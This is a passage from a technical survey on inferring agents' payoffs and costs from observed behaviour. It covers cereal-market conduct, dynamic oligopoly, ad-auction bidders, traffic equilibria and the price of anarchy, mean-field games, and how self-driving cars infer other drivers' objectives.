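If the same firm sets the prices of brands j and r, their entry in Ω is the rate at which brand r's share falls when brand j's price rises. Otherwise, the entry is zero. Changing the assumed conduct changes which entries are zero. The table shows Nevo's median margins, (p − c)/p, and the implied marginal cost under each of three assumptions about conduct.

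| Who sets prices | Margin | 95% confidence interval | Implied cost per dollar of retail price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each brand separately | 35.8% | 24.4% to 46.4% | $0.64 |
| Each firm for all its brands | 42.2% | 29.1% to 55.8% | $0.58 |
| All firms jointly | 72.6% | 62.2% to 97.2% | $0.27 |

The costs include the retailer's share, which Nevo treats as a cost to the manufacturer.

To choose between these assumptions, Nevo needed outside information about costs. Accounting estimates put the margin at about 46%. The price gap between national brands and store brands suggested a lower bound of 31%, and census data suggested an upper bound of about 52% of the retail price. These figures are crude, but they are all far below the 72.6% implied by full collusion, so Nevo rejected that assumption. High margins seem to come from consumers' attachment to particular brands and from each firm owning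 many brands. The test doesn't rule out collusion between two firms or over a few brands.

The conclusion also depends on the demand model. In Nevo's preferred model, children's cereals compete mainly with other children's cereals. In a simpler logit model, when one cereal becomes more expensive, every other cereal gains the same percentage of sales. With the logit estimates, the same test could not reject full collusion.

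Economists can also use changes in demand to test conduct. If the 12 in the two-firm example rose to 15, competing firms with a cost of 6 would charge 9, while colluding firms with a cost of 4 would charge 9.5. But the test works only if the economist knows how costs vary with output. Competing firms would also charge 9.5 if producing more raised their marginal cost from 6 to 6.75.

### Costs of investment

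Economists can't infer the cost of building a plant from today's prices, because the plant pays off over many years and rivals respond to it. So they treat the industry as a Markov game in which the state might be every firm's capacity. Each firm receives a private shock in every period, such as an unusually cheap offer from a builder. A *Markov perfect equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this game in which each firm's policy depends only on the state and its own shock.

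Bajari, Benkard and Levin (2007), in *Estimating Dynamic Models of Imperfect Competition*, estimate such games without computing an equilibrium:

1. Estimate from the data how firms act in each state and how the state changes.
2. Simulate the industry many times under these policies, then again with one firm switching to an alternative policy. Look for costs under which the switch never pays.

If profits are linear in the unknown costs θ, a firm's value is W · θ, where W lists discounted totals such as the number of plants it builds. The simulations have to produce W only once for each policy. The estimate of θ then minimizes the sum of

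min{[W(observed) − W(alternative)] · θ, 0}²

over the alternatives tested, so only profitable deviations count against it. If many values of θ leave no profitable deviation, the method returns bounds.

When firms choose between a few options, a shortcut is to infer the options' relative values from how often firms choose each one. Suppose a new plant would raise a firm's profit by 1 a year from next year on, the discount factor is 0.9, and a firm without the plant builds it in 20% of years. If the private shocks give logit choices with a precision of 1, building must be worth log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 compared with waiting. The extra profit is worth 9 today, so the plant would cost about 10.4 if this were the firm's only chance to build. But a firm that waits can build later, when its shock is more favorable. That option is worth about 2, which lowers the estimated cost to 8.4.

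Errors in the first step carry over into the second, especially when some states are rare. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2007) reduce the dependence on the first step by repeatedly using the estimated payoffs to calculate new choice probabilities, then estimating the payoffs again. Bajari and colleagues note that this has attractive properties if it converges. Neither approach helps with states that firms never reach. If the threat of a price war deters every firm from undercutting the others, the data contain no price war from which to estimate its costs.

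### Do all markets play the same equilibrium?

Few industries have a long enough history for an economist to estimate policies in each market separately, so most studies pool the markets and assume that firms play the same equilibrium in all of them. If they don't, the second step gives the wrong payoffs, as with the pooled towns in the entry game.

In *Pooling data across markets in dynamic Markov games*, Otsu, Pesendorfer and Takahashi (2016) developed tests of this assumption and applied them to Ryan's study of the American cement industry. Ryan had used the two-step method on data from 23 regional markets over 19 years to estimate what the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act cost society. One test compares how often capacity moves from one level to another in each market with how often it does so in the pooled data. Simulations of the pooled model show how large the differences could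 be by chance.

For the years before 1990, differences as large as those observed would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. For later years the figure was 5% to 9%, depending on the version of the test. Another test compared how much time each market spends at each capacity level and found no significant differences in either period, though markets might be similar in this respect even if their firms behave differently.

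These results don't prove that the markets were in different equilibria, because large cities need more cement and firms there may be playing a different game. When Otsu and colleagues grouped the markets by population, the evidence against pooling remained only among the large ones, mainly before 1990. That evidence persisted when they allowed for two unobserved types of market. They describe the findings as suggestive because the sample is small.

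### Predictions that don't require the payoffs

Even with a single equilibrium, investment data rarely determine all of a firm's costs. Suppose one firm decides each year whether to be in a market. It pays an entry cost a year before it starts operating, pays a fixed cost in each year of operation, and receives a scrap value at the end of its last year. With a discount factor of 0.9, raising the entry cost and the scrap value by 9 each and lowering the fixed cost by 1 a year is another case of potential shaping, so it doesn't change the firm's behavior.

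Some predictions are the same for all these costs. A subsidy of 2 for entering has the same effect on behavior whichever cost is the true one. The effect of a program that pays half the entry cost does depend on the true cost, because the program pays 5 if the cost is 10 and 9.5 if it is 19. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) provides a general method for determining which counterfactuals the data identify, including changes to the options an agent has.

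*On the non-identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete games* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2017) argues that counterfactuals in games are not identified even when the corresponding single-agent counterfactuals are. One reason is the averaging problem from Markov games. If a rival is present half the time and a firm earns 5 on average, the firm might earn 8 alone and 2 with the rival, or 6 and 4. A subsidy that keeps the rival in the market permanently would reduce the firm's average profit to 2 in the first case and to 4 in the second. Estimating both profits from prices and sales avoids this problem, but not the problem of equilibrium selection.

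Even when the data don't determine a policy's exact effect, they may still limit it to a range. In *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues calculate this range for outcomes such as average welfare.

All these methods for games also assume that firms correctly predict one another's behavior. Aguirregabiria and Magesan show how to test this with an exclusion restriction in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*. A variable that affects only the rival's profit can influence the firm's choices only by changing what the firm expects the rival to do. If the firm's choices don't respond to that variable as they should given the rival's actual behavior, the firm's expectations are wrong.

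### Bidders who are still learning

Advertisers on a search engine are unlikely to form correct expectations because rivals, search traffic and the platform's rules keep changing. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) therefore assumes only that an advertiser learns well enough to have low regret relative to any fixed bid.

The search engine ranks ads by bid and a quality score. An advertiser pays only when someone clicks, and the price is the lowest bid that would have kept the ad's position. Let ΔP(b′) be the change in average clicks if the advertiser had always bid b′, and ΔC(b′) the change in its average payment. If a click is worth v and regret is at most ε, then

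v ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε for every b′.

Suppose a higher bid would have brought an advertiser 10 more clicks a day for an extra $12, and a lower bid would have lost 20 clicks a day and saved $14. If the advertiser has no regret, a click must be worth between $0.70 and $1.20 to it. If its regret can be as high as $2 a day, the range widens to $0.60 to $1.40.

Now suppose the 10 extra clicks would have cost only $6. With no regret, a click would have to be worth at most $0.60 and at least $0.70, which is impossible. The smallest regret that can explain the bids is about $0.67 a day, which implies a value of about $0.67 per click. Nekipelov and colleagues recover the set of pairs (v, ε) and take as their estimate the pair whose regret is smallest relative to what the best fixed bid would have earned. Estimating the set takes barely more data than estimating values under equilibrium, and the error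 shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of sampled auctions.

They applied the method to a week of Bing data on nine advertisers in one industry that changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour. Each advertiser had many listings, each pairing an ad with a keyword. For about 30% of listings, the smallest possible regret was practically zero or negative. Regret can be negative because an advertiser that adjusts its bids well can beat every fixed bid. For the other listings, the smallest relative regret was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%, so equilibrium would have been a poor assumption for most of the data. Advertisers bid about 60% of their estimated value on average, and slightly less on listings with more regret.

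There was no independent record of the values, so the 60% figure depends on choosing the pair with the smallest regret. An advertiser that consistently bid too little would look like one with a lower value. The method also assumes that a click's value stays the same all week, which Nekipelov and colleagues suspect was false for a few listings. The basic idea isn't specific to search advertising. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) uses a procedure that works with any auction rules. It tries every value from 1 to 60 and keeps the one that gives a bidder the least regret.

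### Inferring the rules from the learners

An observer who knows how agents learn can use the order of their actions as well as their averages. *Advancing Ad Auction Realism* (2023) infers advertisers' values this way, by modeling the learning algorithm directly. *DIML* (An and Du, 2026) instead infers a hidden *mechanism*, the rule that converts everyone's actions into payoffs. For example, an auditor might want to reconstruct a platform's secret bonus scheme.

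They assume that each agent keeps a score Qᵢ for every action. After each round, the agent updates all its scores according to what each action would have earned against the others' latest choices:

Qᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − α) Qᵢ(t) + α uᵢ(·, a₋ᵢ(t)).

The agent then chooses an action by the logit formula, with occasional random exploration. The program represents the mechanism with a neural network. It calculates the scores from the network's current estimate of the mechanism, then adjusts the network so that the scores make the agents' actual next actions more likely.

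Observing agents as they learn can reveal more about their payoffs than observing equilibrium play, because learning agents react to particular actions of their opponents. This helps in the same way as observing them against several opponents. In the stag hunt, for instance, a player who responded only to the partner's last action would reveal both payoff differences, g and h. An and Du prove that when agents make logit responses to their opponents' actions with known precision, the data determine the payoffs up to a constant for each combination of opponents' actions that occurs in them.

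An and Du tested the program on simulated agents, with three or four agents in small games and 40 to 300 in large ones. It recovered payoff differences accurately in both. In games with congestion tolls or contributions to a public good, a model with the right formula built in did even better. Predictions of joint behavior became less accurate as the number of agents grew.

The results were much worse when the program assumed the wrong learning parameters, such as the wrong precision. Part of this is probably the error of scale that Virk and colleagues found. An auditor would have to find out how real advertisers or drivers learn, and what they want, before relying on the recovered mechanism. If an advertiser keeps choosing one type of ad, the method can't distinguish a hidden rebate from a larger benefit to the advertiser's business.

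## How are travel costs inferred from traffic and other large populations?

Waugh and colleagues modeled seven drivers, and Aguirre Salazar and colleagues modeled two, but a city's rush hour has hundreds of thousands. With so many, one driver's choice of route has practically no effect on anyone else's travel time. Traffic engineers therefore track only how many cars use each road, and they usually assume a *Wardrop equilibrium*, in which all the routes in use between any two places take equally long and no unused route is quicker. This is a Nash equilibrium in which each player has a negligible effect on the others.

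### Two roads into town

Suppose two roads lead from a suburb to the city. The first takes 10 + ax minutes and the second takes 20 + by, where x and y are the numbers of cars on them in hundreds. We know the times on empty roads but not a and b, which measure congestion. One morning, counters record x = 20 and y = 10. Both roads are in use, so they must take equally long:

10 + 20a = 20 + 10b.

This holds if a = 2 and b = 3, but also if a = b = 1. The trip takes 50 minutes in the first case and 30 in the second. More mornings with 3,000 cars would only repeat the same equation. But suppose 4,000 cars set out one day, and 2,600 of them take the first road. Then 10 + 26a = 20 + 14b, and the two equations give a = 2 and b = 3. So changes in demand help identify travel costs, much as a change of opponent helps identify payoffs in a small game.

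### Whole road networks

A real network has far too many routes to compare in pairs. Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis (2013), in *Data-Driven Estimation in Equilibrium Using Inverse Optimization*, start from a condition on the flows on individual stretches of road, called links. The flows x* are a Wardrop equilibrium if

Σ cₗ(x*) (xₗ − x*ₗ) ≥ 0 for every feasible x,

where the sum runs over the links l, cₗ is the cost of using link l, and x is feasible if it carries the same trips. A condition of this form is a *variational inequality*. It means that, at current travel times, no other way of routing the same trips would take less time in total. If some drivers were on a slow route, moving them to a quicker one would violate it.

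Real counts never satisfy the condition exactly, so Bertsimas and colleagues replace the zero with −ε and look for costs that make ε small. ε is the drivers' total regret, which is the time they could save if they all switched to the quickest routes and travel times stayed the same. If 2,100 cars took the first road and 900 the second, the trips would take 52 and 47 minutes. The 2,100 drivers could each save 5 minutes, so ε would be 10,500 minutes.

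The program doesn't have to check every feasible x, because the quickest routes are enough. It adds an unknown travel time for each junction and requires that this time rise along a link by no more than the link's cost. If d_w is the number of trips between a pair of places w, and T_w is the resulting time between them, the remaining condition is

Σ cₗ xₗ − Σ d_w T_w ≤ ε.

The flows are observed, so these conditions are linear in the coefficients of the cost function, even if cost is a complicated function of flow. Minimizing ε over several days is then a convex problem that doesn't require computing an equilibrium and still works if the costs allow more than one equilibrium.

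To reduce the number of unknowns, Bertsimas and colleagues assume that the cost of a link is its travel time when empty multiplied by g(flow/capacity), with the same function g for every link. They don't need a formula for g, because the program finds the smoothest increasing function that fits the counts. A normalization rules out zero costs. Although there are infinitely many candidates, the best one is always a weighted sum of known curves, one for each data point, so the computer only has to find the weights. The program can also find the highest and lowest values of g among all functions that fit about equally well.

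A test of this method used simulated traffic in a standard model of Sioux Falls, with 24 junctions and 76 links, and added random errors of up to 10% to the flows. On 500 new simulated days, the predicted flows were off by 5.5% on average. The added errors alone would cause a difference of about that size, so the estimated cost function predicted almost as well as the true one could have. Only a narrow range of functions fit the data. In a simulated market with two firms, the range was wide even with perfect data, because equilibrium prices give information only about revenue near those prices.

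### How much time does selfish driving waste?

Analysts can use the estimated costs to calculate the *price of anarchy*, the total travel time in equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. On the two roads, 3,000 drivers spend 50 minutes each, or 150,000 minutes in total. If 100 of them moved to the second road, the roads would take 48 and 53 minutes, and the total would fall to 149,500, the lowest possible. Drivers have no reason to move, because they ignore the delay they cause others. The price of anarchy in this example is only 1.003. According to the textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), it can reach 4/3 when travel times rise linearly with flow, about 1.63 when they rise with the square of flow, and any value for some other functions. Because the price of anarchy depends on the cost function, an analyst needs a good estimate of that function to calculate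 it.

Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, applied the method to highways in eastern Massachusetts. They had the average speed on more than 13,000 road segments for every minute of 2012, and proceeded as follows:

1. Convert speeds into flows with a standard traffic formula.
2. Make a first estimate of the number of trips between each pair of places, assuming no congestion.
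3. Estimate the cost function on a small network of 24 links.
4. Adjust the numbers of trips on two larger networks, with 74 and 258 links, until the predicted equilibrium is close to the flows from step 1.
5. Calculate the flows that would minimize total travel time.

For evening rush hours in April 2012, the price of anarchy averaged about 1.5 on all three networks, so ideal routing would have cut total travel time by about a third. On the network with 74 links, the daily figure ranged from near 1 to more than 2.2.

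The daily figures are probably unreliable. The network with 74 links is part of the one with 258, but Zhang and colleagues found no obvious correlation between the two networks' daily values. They also used the flows from step 1 as the equilibrium flows, so the ratio reflects drivers' mistakes and errors in the data as well as the effect of selfish routing. With the cost function that traffic models use most often, which rises with the fourth power of flow, selfish routing alone can't produce a ratio above about 2.15. Zhang and colleagues describe all their numbers as estimates and note the limited accuracy of the speed formula.

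*How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017), a study of students' trips to school in Singapore, gives a lower figure, between 1.11 and 1.22. It covers buses and the metro as well as cars, so the two results aren't directly comparable. A city may also have no single figure. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) describes earlier work on Boston, London and New York in which the ratio was 1 in light traffic, rose in moderate traffic, and returned to 1 as traffic increased further.

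### What drivers know and want

Wardrop equilibrium requires drivers to know the travel time on every route and to care about the same things. The students in Singapore had a median regret of 4 minutes 40 seconds, and many of them always took the same route. In their first estimates for Massachusetts, Zhang and colleagues found that 16% of evening drivers between two junctions took a route that takes 21 minutes on empty roads, although another route takes 14. Congestion on the 14-minute route could explain this, but so could habit or a wish to avoid certain roads.

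Ignoring such preferences biases the estimated costs. Suppose the second road into the city is unlit, and drivers dislike this as much as 5 extra minutes. The same flows then imply a = 3 and b = 4.5, so an analyst who left out the preference would underestimate the effect of congestion by a third.

*Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics* (2026) instead models how drivers change routes as they experience new travel times. Its parameters are identified if the record covers at least three days and, on some day at least two days before the record ends, the difference in cost between two routes differs from what drivers initially expected. Drivers would have nothing to learn from if costs always matched their expectations.

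Demand is often unknown too. If counters record 100 cars on each of two consecutive links, there may have been 100 trips over both links or 200 trips over one link each. The three methods in *Calibrating demand models versus adjusting OD matrices with traffic counts* (2026) deal with this ambiguity by penalizing departures from a prior estimate of demand, and they take the cost functions as given. *Origin-Destination Travel Demand Estimation* (2025) estimates demand for five metropolitan highway networks without modeling equilibrium. If the goal is only to predict flows, one option is *WardropNet* (2024), which trains a neural network to choose cost functions whose equilibrium matches observed traffic.

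### Populations that change over time

A *mean-field game* extends the idea of negligible players to Markov games. It has infinitely many identical agents. Each agent's reward r(s, a, μ) and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a, μ) depend on the other agents only through μ, the share of the population in each state. In equilibrium, the policy is a best response to μ, and μ is the distribution that results when everyone follows that policy.

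An observer can estimate μ by counting agents. In *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) hold this estimate fixed, which leaves a single-agent problem, and look for a reward under which no other policy does better than the observed one. They prove that, with unlimited data, the true reward is among the solutions. A reward of zero is also a solution unless the observer rules it out.

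An earlier method treated the population as one decision-maker that maximizes the average reward. Chen and colleagues show that this is right only if the agents fully cooperate. On the two roads, drivers who wanted to minimize everyone's total travel time would count the delay they cause others, which doubles the congestion terms to 2ax and 2by. An observer who assumed drivers behaved this way would infer a = 1 and b = 1.5 from the same flows, half the true values. The observer would then estimate that the roads take 30 and 35 minutes with 2,000 and 1,000 cars, instead of 50 each, and a navigation app using these estimates would send every driver to the first road.

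In simulations with 100 agents, the individual method came close to the experts in all three competitive games, while the population method made larger errors. Both did well in two cooperative games, where the individual method needed less data. Chen and colleagues judged the rewards by the best cooperative outcome they imply, because that outcome is more likely to be unique than an equilibrium is. The test therefore doesn't directly measure how well the rewards predict competitive behavior.

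*Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level* (2026) estimates how much agents care about others together with the cost of labor, and gives conditions for identifying both. Altruism and congestion cannot be estimated separately from flows on the two roads, because only their product affects drivers' choices.

### Entropy and adversarial training

Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2024), in *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework*, avoid choosing a reward, as Waugh and colleagues did for one-shot games. If rewards are linear in known features, two policies that produce the same discounted feature totals earn the same reward, whatever the weights. Among the policies that match the experts' totals and keep the population at μ, Anahtarci and colleagues choose the one with the highest *causal entropy*,

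H(π) = Σ γᵗ E[−log π(aₜ | sₜ)],

where the sum runs over the steps t. This policy earns as much as the experts' policy, so together with μ it is also an equilibrium. The problem isn't convex in the policy, but it becomes convex if the unknowns are the discounted frequencies of each state and action. The argument fails if the program may also choose μ, because matching the features no longer guarantees a best response.

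Linear rewards can be too simple, so *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2025) uses kernels to allow more flexible ones. In a simulated routing game where drivers' preferences reverse depending on the state, the kernel method's policy error was less than a tenth of that from a linear reward with about as many parameters.

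*Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2021) uses adversarial training and assumes that agents get a bonus for randomizing. This bonus is supposed to make the equilibrium unique, but it doesn't always do so, as we saw in the stag hunt.

Other work relaxes the requirements on the data or the population. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adds a hidden variable so that one program can learn from groups with different objectives. *Inverse Problems for Costs and Controls in LQG MFGs* (2026) finds costs consistent with the mean and covariance of the population over time. It needs no other data, but it covers only games with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise.

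### When the whole population uses the copy

Copying the experts can also go wrong in a new way when everyone uses the copied policy. Ramponi, He and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Imitation in Mean-field Games* that everyone will use it in many applications, but earlier methods test it against a population of experts. They measure the copied policy's quality by the *Nash imitation gap*, which is the Nash gap when the whole population follows that policy. The table shows how their upper bounds on this gap grow with the number of steps H.

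| What the copy matches | Transitions don't depend on the population | Transitions depend on the population |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' actions | H² | Exponential in H |
| What happens to experts, for one copy among experts | H | Exponential in H |
| What happens to experts, for a population of copies | H | H² |

Their example shows how small errors can multiply. Agents start in a good state with a reward of 0 and can fall into a bad state, where they stay forever and receive a reward of −1 per step. An agent in the good state falls if it chooses the wrong action. It can also fall after choosing the right one, with a probability that, in one version of the example, equals the share of the population already in the bad state. A traffic jam is similar because each stuck car makes others more likely to get stuck.

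The experts never choose the wrong action, so none of them fall. If a copy chooses it 1% of the time, a single copy among experts has just under a 10% chance of having fallen after ten steps. In a population of such copies, nearly all have fallen by then. Over 25 steps, each copy loses 18.6 on average.

Ramponi and colleagues treat this loss as the Nash imitation gap, but it differs from what an agent could gain by deviating. An agent who always chose the right action would soon fall too, because of everybody else, and would gain only about 0.19. The example shows that imitation can be disastrous for the population while leaving almost no incentive to deviate. The driver who creeps forward is the reverse case, since the copies lost nothing but one driver could gain by deviating.

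The last row of the table suggests training the copies in a population of copies, so that the program can correct errors that build up. The learning problem inside adversarial imitation then becomes one of controlling a whole population instead of a single agent. Ramponi and colleagues leave a practical algorithm for this to future work. They also don't know whether the exponential bounds are tight.

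## How do cars and robots infer the objectives of those around them?

When two cars meet at a highway merge, each driver's braking changes what the other should do. A self-driving car may have only a second or two to work out what the other driver wants. Roboticists model such encounters as *dynamic games*, which are Markov games with continuous positions, speeds and controls. The continuous-time version is called a *differential game*. Agents in these models usually minimize a cost, which is the negative of the reward.

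### A lane merge in equations

Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations*, describe each car by its position (pₓ, p_y), heading ψ and speed v. In every time step of length Δt, the driver chooses an acceleration a and a turning rate ω. The four numbers then become

pₓ + Δt v cos ψ, p_y + Δt v sin ψ, ψ + Δt ω and v + Δt a.

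Each driver's cost is a weighted sum of five features, added up over all steps:

w₁D² − w₂ log d² + w₃v² + w₄ω² + w₅a².

D is the distance to the driver's goal, which counts only in the last few steps, and d is the distance to the other car. The first term represents progress toward the goal, the second keeps the cars apart, and the other three discourage high speed and abrupt movements. For highway driving, Peters and colleagues replace the goal with a target lane and a preferred speed. The observer has to infer each driver's weights from a recording. The weights must sum to 1, which fixes their scale.

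### Does the other driver react?

A much smaller game shows what the observer has to assume. Driver 1 wants to merge in front of driver 2, and both would like a gap of 30 meters. Driver 2 can open the gap by u₂ meters by slowing down, and driver 1 can add u₁ meters by speeding up. Each driver's cost is

uᵢ² + wᵢ (30 − u₁ − u₂)²,

where the first term covers discomfort and lost progress, and wᵢ is how much driver i minds a short gap. A camera records that each driver contributed 10 meters, which left the gap 10 meters short.

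In an *open-loop equilibrium*, each driver commits to a whole sequence of actions at the start, and neither can gain by changing only their own sequence. Setting the derivative of driver 2's cost to zero gives u₂ = 10w₂, so w₂ = 1. The same calculation gives w₁ = 1.

In a *feedback equilibrium*, drivers follow policies that respond to the current state. Suppose driver 2 slows down first and driver 1 sees it. With w₁ = 1, driver 1 makes up half of whatever is still missing, so an extra meter from driver 2 improves the final gap by only half a meter. Driver 2 nevertheless gave 10 meters, which implies that w₂ is 2.

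An analyst who treats driver 1's car as a moving obstacle whose path doesn't depend on driver 2 gets the open-loop estimate. If driver 1 does react, the analyst has underestimated by half how much driver 2, who yields, cares about the gap. The error would matter if a truck that can't speed up replaced driver 1's car. The open-loop estimate predicts that driver 2 would then give 15 meters, and the feedback estimate predicts 20. Leaving the other car out of the model would be worse, because a driver who yields would look like one who prefers to drive slowly.

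Most methods assume open-loop equilibria because they are much easier to compute. *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* (Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2023) defends this choice partly on the grounds that a car can make a new open-loop plan at every step. The car then responds to what others do, although each plan assumes that they won't respond to it.

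The estimated weights depend on the choice of features as much as on the assumed equilibrium. If driver 2 was also slowing for an exit and would have dropped back 4 meters anyway, the first term of the cost should be (u₂ − 4)², and the open-loop estimate of w₂ falls from 1 to 0.6. A neural network could replace the hand-chosen features, but Peters and colleagues note that its parameters would be harder to interpret.

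### Making the recorded path nearly optimal

In a real merge, slowing down now also affects later costs. Let gᵢ be driver i's cost for one step and f the rule that gives the next state. The first-order conditions for an open-loop equilibrium are

∂gᵢ/∂x + λₜ₋₁ − λₜ ∂f/∂x = 0 and ∂gᵢ/∂uᵢ − λₜ ∂f/∂uᵢ = 0

at every step t. The *costate* λₜ measures how much a small change in the next state would reduce driver i's remaining cost.

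If the observer knows the whole path and every control exactly, only the weights and costates are unknown, and the equations are linear in both. *Residual methods*, which Rothfuß and others developed for games in 2017, find the weights that minimize the sum of squared violations of these equations. They can find each driver's weights separately, without computing an equilibrium.

These conditions only rule out gains from small changes. Two cars approaching each other on a narrow road might satisfy them by both keeping left or both keeping right, even if one way is better for everyone. An observer can still infer the drivers' weights from such a *local equilibrium*, which is useful because people rarely find the best path. But even with the correct weights, a forecast could put the cars on the wrong side.

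Noise is a bigger problem for residual methods. Cameras and laser scanners measure positions, so the observer has to calculate accelerations from those positions. With time steps of a tenth of a second, independent position errors of 10 centimeters cause acceleration errors of about 25 m/s², several times as strong as hard braking.

### Estimating the path and the costs together

In their 2021 method, Peters and colleagues treat the true path as unknown too. They look for the path, controls, costates and weights that make the observations most likely, on the condition that the path exactly satisfies the equilibrium equations. The program works in two steps:

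1. Find the path that best fits the observations and that a car could physically drive, ignoring the drivers' objectives.
2. Starting from this path, add the equilibrium conditions and adjust everything together.

The equilibrium conditions help fill in what the sensors missed. If a noisy measurement suggests that a car swerved for a tenth of a second, the program can discount it because no plausible driver would have wanted to do that. However, the unknown weights now multiply unknown positions, so the problem is no longer convex and the program may stop at a solution that is only locally optimal.

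Peters and colleagues tested their joint method on 880 noisy 25-second recordings of two simulated cars avoiding a collision. Without noise, both the joint method and a residual method found the true weights. As noise increased, the residual method's estimates quickly got worse. In 104 cases, or 218 when the cars' speeds were also hidden, it produced weights for which the computer couldn't find an equilibrium, which never happened with the joint method.

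The joint method also did better in a test with five cars on a highway. Hiding the cars' speeds hardly affected the residual method's average error in the weights but made its forecasts much worse, because some weights affect a car's motion far more than others. All the simulated drivers followed an open-loop equilibrium with the same features the program assumed, so these tests measure robustness to noise and provide little evidence about real drivers.

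The number of unknowns also grows quickly. Each driver has four costates for every car (two for position, one for heading and one for speed), which makes 16 costates per time step with two cars, 100 with five and 1,600 with twenty.

### Inferring while driving

A self-driving car can't wait for a complete recording before inferring other drivers' objectives, so the 2023 version by Peters and colleagues uses a moving window of a fixed number of past and future steps. The observations cover only the past steps, but the equilibrium conditions apply to the whole window, so the future part of the solution is a forecast. Including future steps also improves the estimates, because behavior such as slowing before a merge makes sense only given what is about to happen.

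*LUCIDGames*, which Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester introduced in 2021, instead keeps a running estimate of the unknown parameters in the form of a Gaussian distribution. At each update, it solves the game for a few selected parameter values around the current average, compares the predicted motion with the observed motion, and shifts the distribution toward the values that predicted well. This technique, an unscented Kalman filter, needs far fewer game solutions than trying values at random. But a Gaussian has only one peak, so if a driver will either turn left or go straight, the estimate may center on a point between the two goals where the driver would never go.

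In 2023, Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora published a method that computes how the equilibrium changes with the parameters. Let F(z, θ) = 0 stand for all the equilibrium conditions that hold with equality, where z contains the paths and multipliers and θ the unknown parameters. If θ changes slightly, z must change so that F remains zero:

(∂F/∂z)(dz/dθ) = −∂F/∂θ.

As in Ling and colleagues' program for zero-sum games, this is a linear system that takes little extra time to solve. In the merge example, suppose w₁ is known to be 1 and the program's initial estimate of w₂ is 0.5. In the open-loop equilibrium, driver 2 then gives 6 meters instead of the observed 10. The derivative is 9.6, so raising w₂ by 0.1 would add almost a meter, and the program raises it. The method also allows for hard limits, such as the edge of the road, by including in F only the limits that the cars reach.

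Li and others, also in 2023, estimated costs from feedback equilibria using noisy and incomplete observations. Solving for a feedback equilibrium takes longer because each driver's policy depends on how the others would respond in every state. Programs usually start with a guessed path, approximate the motion around it as linear and the costs as quadratic, and work backward from the last step to find a better path. They then repeat the process around the new path.

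Mehr and others (2023) also allow for drivers' mistakes, much as in a quantal response equilibrium. With linear motion and quadratic costs, each driver's choices form a bell curve around the best action. The program adjusts its weights to reduce the difference between the behavior they produce and the demonstrations.

### When several objectives fit

Even a perfect recording of behavior may fit more than one objective. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a car stuck behind a slower one on a single-lane road. The stuck car's speed shows only that its driver doesn't want to go any slower. Many preferred speeds fit equally well, and a method that returns a single best-fitting value has to pick one of them.

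Their program instead estimates a probability distribution over possible objectives. During training, one neural network takes a short recording and produces a distribution over a set of hidden numbers, and another converts draws from this distribution into possible objectives. A game solver calculates how cars with these objectives would drive. Training adjusts both networks to make the calculated paths match the recordings, using the derivatives described above, so nobody has to label the recordings with the drivers' true objectives. Training took about 14 hours on a desktop computer. Afterwards, the program can draw 1,000 possible objectives in about 7 milliseconds without solving any games.

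Jain and colleagues tested this at a simulated intersection where an oncoming car was equally likely to go straight or turn left across the self-driving car's path. The table shows how often the cars collided when the oncoming car turned left. A collision here means the cars came closer than they ever did when the planner knew the other car's goal.

| How the planner chose the other car's goal | Other car arrived first | Self-driving car arrived first |
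|---|---|---|
| Considered both goals, weighted by probability | 0% | 0.86% |
| Most probable goal | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Best-fitting goal | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Best-fitting goal, with the search starting from a typical goal | 16.28% | 6.03% |
| Typical goal, ignoring the observations | 17.83% | 7.59% |

Choosing the goal that best fit the observations was hardly safer than ignoring them. Both goals predict the same motion until the other car starts to turn, so before then the search returns an almost arbitrary answer. The self-driving car may then commit to crossing before it discovers the error. Most of the benefit came from knowing which goals were common. Considering both goals instead of only the more probable one made a much smaller difference.

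The program can also use images. In one test, blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight, as a stand-in for turn signals. When the other car turned left and arrived first, adding images reduced collisions from 1.57% to 0%. In another test, trucks never turned left. When the other vehicle was a car turning left, adding images reduced collisions from 1.73% to 0.58%. Each version had only 500 runs, and only some involved these left turns, so the differences may amount to a couple of collisions. There is better evidence that images prevented unnecessary steering when the other vehicle went straight. All the tests were simulations, and the other driver always solved the same type of game that the program assumed.

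### Updating after every measurement

Bianchin, Lefringhausen and Hirche (2026), in *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games*, obtain a distribution by a simpler route that also works for feedback equilibria. Let Vᵢ(x) be agent i's remaining cost from state x. In a feedback equilibrium,

Qᵢ(x) + uᵢᵀRᵢuᵢ + ∇Vᵢ(x) · ẋ = 0,

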